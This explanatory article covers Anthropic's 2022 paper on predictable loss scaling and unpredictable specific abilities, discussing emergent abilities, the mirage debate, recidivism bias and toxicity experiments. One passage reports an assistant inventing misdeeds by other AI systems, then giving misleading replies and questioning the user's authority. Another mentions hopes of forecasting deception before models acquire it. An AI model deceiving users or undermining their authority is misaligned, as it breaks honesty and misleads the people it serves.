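# Anthropic's 2022 paper "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models"

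## The paper, its authors and the scaling laws it starts from

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) is a paper by Deep Ganguli, Jack Clark and 28 colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models. It is about large generative models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text or images and can then generate new text or images. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was the best-known example when the paper came out.

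"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" argues that as developers make a generative model bigger and train it on more data with more computing power, its average performance improves along a curve they can predict, but that nobody can foresee which particular abilities the model will have, what people will feed into it or what it will answer.

Anthropic posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 15 February 2022. In June the authors presented it in Seoul at FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They wanted policymakers to read it as well as engineers and academics. Anthropic followed it with a short policy memo in September.

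An appendix lists each author's contributions. Clark, Ganguli and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the text. Clark conceived the first drafts and developed the policy argument. Ganguli ran the experiments, drew the figures and helped frame the main claims, while Amodei guided the overall framing. Jared Kaplan helped conceive the project and wrote the software for the experiments. Chris Olah contributed material on how abilities can appear abruptly, Danny Hernandez on the computing power of universities and companies, and Dawn Drain on what developers do with scaling laws. Many of the remaining authors were engineers who trained the models and kept the computers running.

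Few of these observations were new on their own. Other researchers had already measured scaling laws and reported surprising abilities and harmful outputs. Ganguli and colleagues claim novelty only for the combined picture that the same models are predictable in one respect and unpredictable in several others, and that the predictable part gives companies a reason to keep building them.

### Loss, parameters and power laws

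A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. To train a language model, developers run text through it one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training program slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

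Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is the average, over a large stretch of text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30, and a model that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 10 in the first example.

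A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's loss to the resources that go into it. It is usually a power law, so each doubling of a resource, for example, multiplies the loss by the same factor. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, points out that a power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A developer can therefore train a few small, cheap models and extend the line through their losses to predict the loss of a much more expensive one.

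The law that Ganguli and colleagues start from comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Five of its ten authors had moved to Anthropic by 2022 and contributed to the later paper too, Kaplan and Amodei among them. For a model with N parameters and ample training text, they found

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

where α is about 0.076 and N_c is about 8.8 × 10^13, or 88 trillion. N leaves out the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. Put in 1.5 billion parameters and the formula gives a loss of 2.30. Put in 15 billion and it gives 1.93. The ratio is 10^−0.076, or 0.84, so ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16%, and the next tenfold increase cuts what is left by another 16%. In terms of probability, the model goes from giving the right token about one chance in ten to giving it about one in seven.

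According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. People were impressed instead by how far the line stayed straight. Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, and saw no bend at the upper end. They found similar laws for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for optimally allocated computing power (0.050). They could change the network's shape, varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, with little effect on the loss.

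The 15-billion figure above lies outside the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured. The constant N_c has no deeper meaning, since its value depends on how text is split into tokens. Each law also holds only while the other resources are plentiful, so a huge model trained on too little text will have a higher loss than the law predicts. The trend cannot continue forever, and Kaplan and colleagues expected it to flatten before the loss reached zero, although nothing in the formula makes it do so.

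Six weeks after the Anthropic paper appeared, a team at DeepMind corrected the practical advice that developers had drawn from this work. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow in equal proportion. Their formula has a separate term for each:

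L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. E, a term Kaplan's formula lacked, is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language itself is partly unpredictable.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new proportions on a large model. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. With the same computing budget, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

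Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to two features of the 2020 work. Kaplan's team used a fixed training schedule, which made models trained on less text look worse than they needed to, and most of its models were small. Later work, reviewed in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), also traced the gap to how each team counted parameters, warmed up training and tuned its settings, all of which matter most in small models.

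The correction does little harm to Ganguli and colleagues' argument, which requires loss to be predictable but does not depend on any one training recipe. Chinchilla even supports the argument, because a curve fitted to models of at most 16 billion parameters led to a good design for one more than four times as large. But the correction also shows that a scaling law describes the results of a particular way of training. For two years the leading laboratories had followed a precise formula that gave them the wrong balance between model size and training data.

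### From loss to usefulness

Customers pay for programs that translate, answer questions or write code, not for a low loss, so the argument has to connect text prediction to performance on such tasks. Ganguli and colleagues use the term "smooth general capability scaling" to mean that loss falls predictably with scale and that average performance across many tasks rises with scale too.

The first half is better established than the second. It is a measured curve with a formula, while the second is a tendency that researchers have observed only in the average across tasks. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" says explicitly that this tendency may not hold for any single task, and some abilities stay near zero and then jump.

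Newer measurements support this caution. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tried to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. The averages followed smooth curves, but as models grew, accuracy rose steadily on some tasks, stalled on some and fell on others. The standard method fits an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy for each task. Even with the true future loss, which removed any error from predicting the loss, this method missed the accuracy by 3.56 percentage points on average. Hu and colleagues' own predictor, which tracked the loss on individual tokens and the earlier accuracy scores, missed by 1.99. They argue that averaging discards information, because two models can have the same loss and be good at different things.

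Lourie and colleagues cite one result that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, but another that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same data. If both are right, loss determines a model's abilities for a given set of training data, but those abilities are hard to predict beforehand.

### What developers do with scaling laws

Drain's list in the appendix has five uses:

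- finding the lowest loss that a given computing budget can buy, and so what a large model will cost;
- judging whether size alone might bring an ability that smaller models lack;
- checking whether some clever change to the design still helps in large models, or whether the staff would do better to spend their time on scale;
- finding bugs, because a bigger model that does no better than a smaller one probably has a fault in its data, its arithmetic or its hardware;
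- comparing models of different sizes fairly, for instance by working out that a new method is worth as much as a 10% increase in size.

Developers still work this way. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) explains that testing every choice of architecture, data mixture and training settings at full size would cost far too much, so researchers usually fit a power law to smaller runs and extrapolate. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company fitted a scaling law to a series of small models to judge a new training recipe, which is almost the same as the fifth use on Drain's list. By that measure, the recipe needed less than a tenth of the computing power of Meta's previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, to reach the same capabilities.

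The small runs take more compute than they seem to, because each model size has to be trained with many combinations of settings. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 combinations at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated badly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are sensitive to their training settings, and a badly tuned one puts a point in the wrong place on the graph.

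Loss has also become a public measure of progress. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This is a trend over time and not a scaling law, since better methods as well as larger budgets reduce the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on this measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but prefer other ways of slowing AI progress, partly because developers could game the measure.

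A limit on loss would also miss capability that models gain later in training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had about the same loss after their first stage of training, yet GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the training program rewards good answers. In 2022 a developer could treat the loss of the basic model as a fair guide to its general ability, but that now holds only for models that go through similar training afterwards.

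### The film-recommendation experiment

Ganguli tested whether language models could predict people's taste in films, to show how a scaling trend might be used to estimate the economic value of a useful ability. Recommendation is an established business with its own specialised software, so the models could be compared with that software.

The data came from MovieLens 1M, a public collection of a million ratings in which some 6,000 people score some 4,000 films from 1 to 5. The average user has rated about 160 films, so 96% of the possible ratings are missing, and the task is to predict them. Ganguli held back 1% of the ratings, about 10,000, for testing.

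The prompt was a single unfinished sentence. It gave the user's age, gender and occupation, listed films the user had already rated and their ratings, then named the film in question and stopped just before its rating. The list held at most 500 ratings, chosen at random if a user had more, because the models could process only a limited amount of text at once. Ganguli calculated each prediction as the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave to each number's token. If a model gave 4 and 5 a probability of 50% each, the prediction was 4.5. The prompt contained no worked examples from other users. Ganguli had tried including a few, but they left room for only a handful of ratings per person, and the errors were far larger.

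The measure was root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. An error of 1 means a typical prediction is off by about one point.

| Method | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.91 |
| Smallest language model | 1.06 |
| Each film's average rating | 0.98 |
| Largest language model | 0.94 |
| Best specialised system | 0.82 |

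Error fell smoothly as the models grew. The smallest did worse than the simple baseline, which predicts each film's average rating for every user, while the largest beat it and closed about a quarter of the gap between the baseline and the best specialised system. Nobody had trained these models to recommend anything, and they were given about a hundredth of the rating data used to train the specialised system. The authors note that the models did have the advantage of being trained on a lot of internet writing about films.

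Ganguli and colleagues then extended the line to estimate how large a language model would have to be to match the specialised system. They got 800 trillion parameters, about 15,000 times the 52 billion in the paper's largest model. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, such a model would also need about 16 quadrillion tokens of text, more than 10,000 times what Chinchilla was trained on. The figure is worth very little as a forecast because it extends a trend from one dataset over four more powers of ten, and the authors add that better algorithms could shift the whole line.

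The trend gives an investor a clear reason not to build a recommendation system this way. Trends can discourage spending as well as encourage it, and the developer finds out before paying for the large model. The authors think that a model trained specifically on film ratings might have given the opposite result. In either case, the developer could learn only the average error from the trend, and not, for example, which films the system would push on which people.

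## Sudden jumps in single abilities, and whether they are real

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" calls a sudden jump in a single ability "abrupt specific capability scaling". As models grow, the loss falls smoothly, but performance on one task stays near zero or near chance until models pass a certain size, and then rises sharply.

Anthropic's researchers compare the situation to the weather. Nobody can say in January whether 14 June will be hot, but we can predict that summer will be warmer than winter, because an average over many days varies much less than any one day. Loss is also an average, taken over all the test text, and any one task makes up only a small part of it. Suppose that one token in 100,000 of the test text is the answer to a sum, and that the loss on those tokens drops from 2 to 0 from one model to the next. This lowers the average loss by 0.00002,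 too little to notice on a graph. The comparison is loose in one respect, because an ability, unlike a hot day, usually lasts.

One of the paper's three examples of a sudden jump is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the correct answer less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%.

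The next example is DeepMind's Gopher on the MMLU exam, where guessing scores 25%. Versions with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Those sizes are nearly fifty times apart, so we can't tell from these numbers alone whether the score rose suddenly or gradually.

The last and smallest jump is in Google models that write short programs. The share of their programs that solved the given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after hardly changing over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

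Anthropic's researchers had only an informal impression of how common sudden jumps are. In their experience, jumps occur "in only a minority of tasks" but "are not especially rare".

### Emergent abilities

Four months later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularised the term "emergent abilities", which most people now use. Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they list more than twenty examples from several companies' models. Many come from BIG-bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers.

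Some sudden jumps involve techniques for prompting or training a model. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not help small models, but began to help at around 100 billion parameters. Training models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved one with 68 billion. A researcher who tried either technique on a small model would have had good reason to drop it.

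The size at which an ability appears is not fixed. Wei and colleagues count 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and Google's 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did about as well as guessing, while a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's later PaLM did better. They suggest that better training data and design changes may explain this. Within months, other researchers also got instruction-following to work in an 11-billion-parameter model.

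Arguments about such cases often mix up three questions: whether performance really jumps, whether anyone could have predicted when, and whether anyone was tracking a measurement that would have given warning. People can sometimes predict a real jump, and they can be surprised by a smooth change if nobody measures it.

### Does the marking create the jump?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer on an arithmetic problem counts only when every digit is right, a model can improve a lot before its score rises noticeably. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L.

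The table applies this to a four-digit answer. The per-digit accuracies are illustrative, not measured, and were picked to match GPT-3's addition scores.

| GPT-3 size | Assumed accuracy per digit | All four digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | 30% | about 1% | 2.8 |
| 13 billion | 53% | 8% | 1.9 |
| 175 billion | 95% | about 80% | 0.2 |

Guessing would get 10% of digits right, so on these figures even the smallest model has learned something about addition. All-or-nothing marking hides nearly all of that learning. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent and use the formula only as an approximation.

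They then tested the idea on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to the public, having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing marking, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers re-marked the same answers by counting how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one, scores improved steadily instead. They also wrote more test questions, since a test of 100 questions can hardly detect an accuracy of 0.1%. With enough questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under the original marking.

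For BIG-bench, Schaeffer and colleagues relied mostly on published results. Two of its 39 preferred scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One was exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and zero otherwise. When they re-marked LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared. They also produced jumps deliberately. Networks for reading handwritten digits improved steadily with size, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when a success required reading a whole set of digits correctly.

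Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) describes a task in which models had to name a film from a row of emojis. The simplest models produced nonsense, mid-sized ones answered *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. Exact-match scoring gives the first two answers zero, although the second was at least the name of a film.

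Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for this work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his colleagues are more careful. They write that earlier claims of emergence are probably artefacts, but they explicitly do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

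Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They checked six BIG-bench tasks with jumps and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores stayed flat. They still thought the scoring method was at most part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer that one mistake could make wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring also has a sharp threshold.

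Strict marking also has a practical justification, because a person who needs a sum done has no use for an answer with only three of its four digits right. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares the model to an athlete in training, whose jump height rises gradually while her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. The post accepts that many sudden jumps in ability vanish under another measure. It denies that all of them are mirages, because reasoning often requires several steps that must all succeed, and for such work a strict standard reflects what the task requires.

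### What a smooth curve can predict

Alignment researchers argued over the same point online in 2022, before Schaeffer's paper. One noticed that on seven BIG-bench tasks where scores rose suddenly, the log-likelihood of the right answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it) rose smoothly. He hoped researchers could use such curves to predict dangerous abilities, such as deception, before models had them.

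Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, largely agreed. He thought the Anthropic paper, which inferred from the jumps that future abilities may be unpredictable, gave readers a less accurate picture than the view that jumps conceal smooth change. He conceded that the evidence for both views was speculative. As a test, he proposed showing someone only the small models' results and the definition of success, then asking them to predict how the large model would do. He expected them to succeed.

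The replies were sceptical. One critic asked which point on each smooth line marked the coming jump. The post had shown lines only for tasks that did jump, and if tasks that stay flat have equally smooth lines, the lines don't help a forecaster. Someone else asked what log-likelihood one would plot for an ability like hacking a chip's firmware, which has no single right answer. A third person pointed to a graph by Wei and colleagues in which the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together and separated only beyond a certain amount of computing power, so a forecaster who tracked only the right answers would have misread it.

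The critic also gave an example of a measurement that hid an ability. On a logic task called Web of Lies, Google's models scored 50%, no better than guessing, at every size. When researchers prompted the same models to reason step by step, scores rose with model size from about 45% to nearly 100%. This was consistent with Christiano's position, because he thought that if an ability surprised people, they would probably find afterwards that they had not known what to measure.

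OpenAI came close to running his test on GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. It used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's final loss and its results on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The programming forecast used the average logarithm of the pass rate, a smooth measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. But GPT-4 did very well on a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they got larger, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4.

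Experts have also misjudged why an ability did not improve as models grew. GPT-3 did no better than guessing at Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Wei and colleagues recount that GPT-3's developers suspected its basic design was the cause and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model of the same general design, later did better than guessing, which showed that more scale was enough.

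So developers can forecast some scores well, if they choose a suitable measure and already have smaller models that sometimes succeed. But Lourie and colleagues' 2025 review, the source of the 39% figure given earlier, found that most tasks do not scale reliably. Scores on some of those tasks stall, fluctuate or fall instead of jumping, so forecasting single abilities would be hard even without sudden jumps.

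### Jumps that survive smoother marking

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained under smooth measures, which suggests that marking is not the whole explanation. They compared models by loss instead of size, and included copies saved partway through training. On MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, accuracy stayed near the guessing level until the loss fell below a threshold, and then began to rise. They repeated the analysis with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score. The turning point appeared in all three measures, including the Brier score, which had removed the jumps in LaMDA's results.

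This result supports both the view that abilities can be forecast and the view that sudden jumps are real. If the threshold is the same for larger models, developers can use a scaling law to estimate fairly well when they will reach it. But no one can know where the threshold is until someone has a model that has passed it.

Chance also plays a part. Every training run starts from random parameters set by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) taught addition to models that differed only in their seeds, then tested them on longer sums. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained when the researchers switched to a continuous measure, the highest loss on any one token of the answer, to rule out an effect of the scoring method.

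In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked inside language models for the cause of sudden jumps in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a public family of models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each, for a total of 50 training runs. One task was to continue a repeated string of digits. A model counted as having the ability once it gave the correct next token the highest probability, and the researchers searched up to 154 saved copies from each run for the first one that did this.

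The moment when a model learned the task varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Even the probability of the right token, which is a smooth measure, stayed very low until it rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The team saw the same behaviour on three more tasks, including working out from a sentence who was receiving something.

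The jumps coincided with a change in the models' attention heads, the parts of the network that set how much weight each earlier token gets in predicting the next. Before a jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly across tokens, and afterwards they concentrated it on the few that mattered. Baherwani and colleagues then put the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a jump into the copy of the model from just before it. This gave the earlier copy most of the later copy's improvement, which is good evidence that the patterns cause the ability.

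They also built an artificial task with a known pattern. A small model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 new ones, each determined by three of the originals. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time it learned another set of three. When the researchers biased its attention towards the right bits from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once, so the slow part was finding those bits.

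These experiments suggest how a jump within each model can coexist with a gradual trend across many models. Suppose the chance of learning a task rises steadily with size, from 20% to 50% to 80%. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might see failure, failure and success, which looks like a sudden jump. If it trained a hundred at each size, the average success rate would rise smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also describes gradual curves across populations of models alongside clustered results for individual models. But no laboratory can afford to train a hundred copies of its largest model, so in practice it sees only one result at that size.

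The largest Pythia model in the study is more than 400 times smaller than GPT-3, and copying digits is very different from writing software. There is strong evidence that real jumps happen, but only weak evidence about how many of the famous ones were real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, similarly concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. The Anthropic paper's examples do not settle the matter, because its arithmetic case is the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues could smooth out by using a different measure.

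### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, is a higher-stakes test case than addition. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and acting independently. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw a step up from earlier models, but as part of an already rapid trend of improvement.

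The two accounts are compatible. Performance did jump, but it was already above zero and rising, so the jump fits the paper's definition of an abrupt one only loosely. A forecaster who followed the trend would have expected much better security skills in 2026 but would not have known how far this particular model would go. Anthropic's statement that nobody trained the skills directly has little to do with whether anyone could have foreseen them, since nobody trained GPT-3 specifically to add either. The Institute could place the model on a trend because it had already tested the security skills of earlier models.

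## Uses and outputs that nobody tested for

Researchers could plot GPT-3's addition scores because someone had thought to test it on addition. But a large language model accepts any text on any subject, and its developer can try only a tiny share of what users will type. An ability or a fault can therefore go unnoticed until someone happens to enter a prompt that reveals it. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" calls this the open-endedness of inputs. Outputs are open-ended too, because a developer can't know in advance how the model will answer even a fixed question. According to the paper, programs with both properties have existed for decades, but large generative models are new in how capable they are and how many subjects they cover.

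### A fantasy game with a general model inside

The makers of the text adventure game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, which means they trained it further on a narrower kind of text. Players discovered that with the right input they could get the game to discuss any topic, so they could use it to access GPT-3 for other purposes. Enough people did this that Nick Walton, the game's creator, warned in 2020 that it was a poor test of GPT-3, because the first reply to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2.

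This shows that a narrow product can have all the abilities of the general model it is built on. It is weaker evidence that models have abilities nobody knows about, because the range of GPT-3's abilities was already public. Ganguli ran an experiment to look for evidence of such abilities.

### Predicting who will commit another crime

"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" uses the example of recidivism prediction, which means estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers say language models should not be used for this, and they agree with critics who oppose using any machine learning for it. They chose the example because the harm is obvious, and they expected subtler cases elsewhere.

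The experiment compared language models with COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores a defendant's risk of committing a misdemeanour or felony within two years. COMPAS uses 137 features of the defendant and their criminal record, which do not include race, though some may correlate with it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with records of who had reoffended, and found the scores inaccurate and racially biased. Two years later Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of defendants to people with little or no experience of criminal justice, and these people's predictions had inaccuracies and biases similar to those of COMPAS.

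Ganguli gave language models of up to 52 billion parameters Dressel and Farid's description of each defendant, which included sex, age, current charge, prior convictions and juvenile record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. A second version added race. Before each question, the prompt included 50 other defendants chosen at random (less than 1% of the data), with the correct answers. Ganguli rescaled the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next token to add up to 1, then compared the result with what the defendant had done.

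Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model was right for 63% of defendants, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Including race made no significant difference to accuracy.

It did affect who suffered from the errors. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the predictor classified as likely to reoffend. The rate for Black defendants divided by the rate for white defendants should be 1 if the predictor treats both groups alike in this respect.

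| Predictor | False positives, Black defendants | False positives, white defendants | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 45% | 24% | 1.92 |
| Largest model, race included | 30% | 12.6% | 2.21 |
| Largest model, race omitted | not reported | not reported | 1.5 |

The figures for the model do not quite agree. Dividing 30 by 12.6 gives about 2.4, not 2.21, and rounding cannot account for the difference. The paper does not explain it. Either ratio is worse than COMPAS's.

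It is harder to say whether the model was less fair overall. It wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups than COMPAS did, and the gap between the groups was 17 percentage points, compared with 21 for COMPAS. But it was slightly less accurate, so it must have missed more of the people who reoffended. A court might prefer the model if it cared most about wrongly flagging innocent people, but would prefer COMPAS if it looked only at the ratio.

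The paper notes that there are many measures of fairness and that no single algorithm can satisfy all of them. Ganguli checked another measure, the accuracy for Black defendants divided by the accuracy for white defendants, which was 0.97 for COMPAS. The language models showed no clear trend with size, though the largest did slightly worse than COMPAS. The paper also warns that datasets like this one contain measurement errors and biases, so researchers can learn little about real courts from them without also studying the justice system that produced them. Because COMPAS is proprietary, any comparison with it is imprecise.

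The authors suspect that the bias came partly from the 50 examples and partly from the models' training text. They consider the ability itself equally important. Nobody had trained these models to predict crime, yet with a short prompt and 50 past cases, their predictions were nearly as accurate as those of a specialised product.

### Answers that vary

The program that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different texts.

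The paper's example of an unforeseen answer comes from a conversation with an assistant built on the 52-billion-parameter model. Someone asked the assistant to say something offensive, and it instead listed offences supposedly committed by other AI systems, including IBM's Watson and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Both systems had real problems, but not the ones listed, and the year given for Watson was also wrong. When the person asked whether the examples were correct, the assistant gave misleading replies and questioned the person's authority. The paper doesn't report anyone repeating the request, so the example can't show how much the answers vary.

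Ganguli tested whether larger models produce more toxic text, meaning text that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. He had models of several sizes continue 1,000 snippets of internet text, half of them toxic, 25 times each, which gave 25,000 continuations per model. An open-source program scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Because toxic prompts tend to produce toxic continuations in any model, he fitted a regression to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of model size. Toxicity rose smoothly and significantly with size. DeepMind's researchers had seen a very similar trend with Gopher.

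It is unclear how much of this rise a reader would notice, because people often disagree about texts with the same score. Automatic scorers can also be biased on text by or about certain minority groups. The experiment used a less common scorer, which the authors believed was similar to the one most such studies use. They reported only the average effect of model size, not the spread among the 25 continuations, which would have measured open-endedness more directly.

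The variety of a model's outputs can be useful. The same appendix links to more than 3,000 imitation poems that a large model generated. Some impressed the authors, though they admit they had no formal way to judge them.

### Sudden harms, or unexamined ones?

The paper introduces the recidivism test by saying that "such abrupt emergence" probably occurs in many other contexts. The paper's own results are not very abrupt. Accuracy rose with model size, toxicity rose smoothly, and so did the false positive ratio from around 12 billion parameters. A developer who had measured toxicity in small models could have extrapolated the trend to larger ones, as Ganguli did with film ratings. The false positive ratio is less clear, because someone who tested only models well below 12 billion parameters might have had little warning of the increase.

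These experiments are better evidence that harms go unexamined than that they appear suddenly. Unexamined harms are still a serious problem for developers. Measuring a harm on models of several sizes is fairly easy once someone has thought of it, but developers can't list every possible harm.

Ganguli made both arguments to Quanta Magazine in 2023. He said that "larger models abruptly become more biased", citing results on a test of social stereotypes, and that to study emergent behaviour, "you have to have a case in mind". The second remark fits his 2022 experiments better. He added that nobody knew how to tell in which applications a capacity for harm would arise smoothly and in which it would arise unpredictably.

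### Asking a model to avoid bias

The models in the 2022 experiments also lacked the safety training that developers now give their products, so their bias and toxicity scores are weak evidence about a current assistant. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) studied models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. These models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge which answers deserve the reward.

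One of the tests was BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions about nine kinds of stereotype, including age, religion and disability. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text gives no clue, so the correct answer is "unknown". Answering "the grandfather" follows a stereotype about old people and technology. A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means every answer other than "unknown" matched a negative stereotype.

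Without instructions, larger models were more biased. Adding a sentence that asked for an unbiased answer reversed this trend. When Ganguli and colleagues also had the model write about how to avoid bias before it answered, the largest model's bias score fell by 84%. The instructions began to work in models with about 22 billion parameters. The researchers didn't define bias for the models or tell them how they would score the answers, so the models must have relied on what they had already learned about the concept.

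Instructions to avoid bias sometimes led the model to overcorrect. In a test about admitting students to a law school course, the largest model favoured white applicants over otherwise identical Black ones by 3 percentage points. Told not to rely on race and to reason first, it favoured Black applicants by 7 points. With both instructions, the model treated the two groups equally after about 200 steps of feedback training, and more training led it to favour Black applicants. In a third test, on pronouns for people in various jobs, instructions could make the model choose pronouns without regard to the real share of women in each job or match that share closely. The researchers say it isn't clear which of these is fairer.

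Other researchers have questioned the extent of this ability. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes, as its title suggests, that a model needs 22 billion parameters to self-correct. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) tested models' behaviour and analysed their internal states. It concludes that the models were not morally sensitive and made poor use of outside feedback when correcting themselves. A model could have both weaknesses and still give less biased answers on BBQ, so this conclusion challenges the name "moral self-correction" more than the measured drop in bias.

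The technique has a more basic limit for open-ended models, because people can only tell a model to avoid harms they have already recognised. An instruction to avoid stereotypes, for example, does nothing about a different harm that nobody has identified.

### What testing caught and missed in 2026

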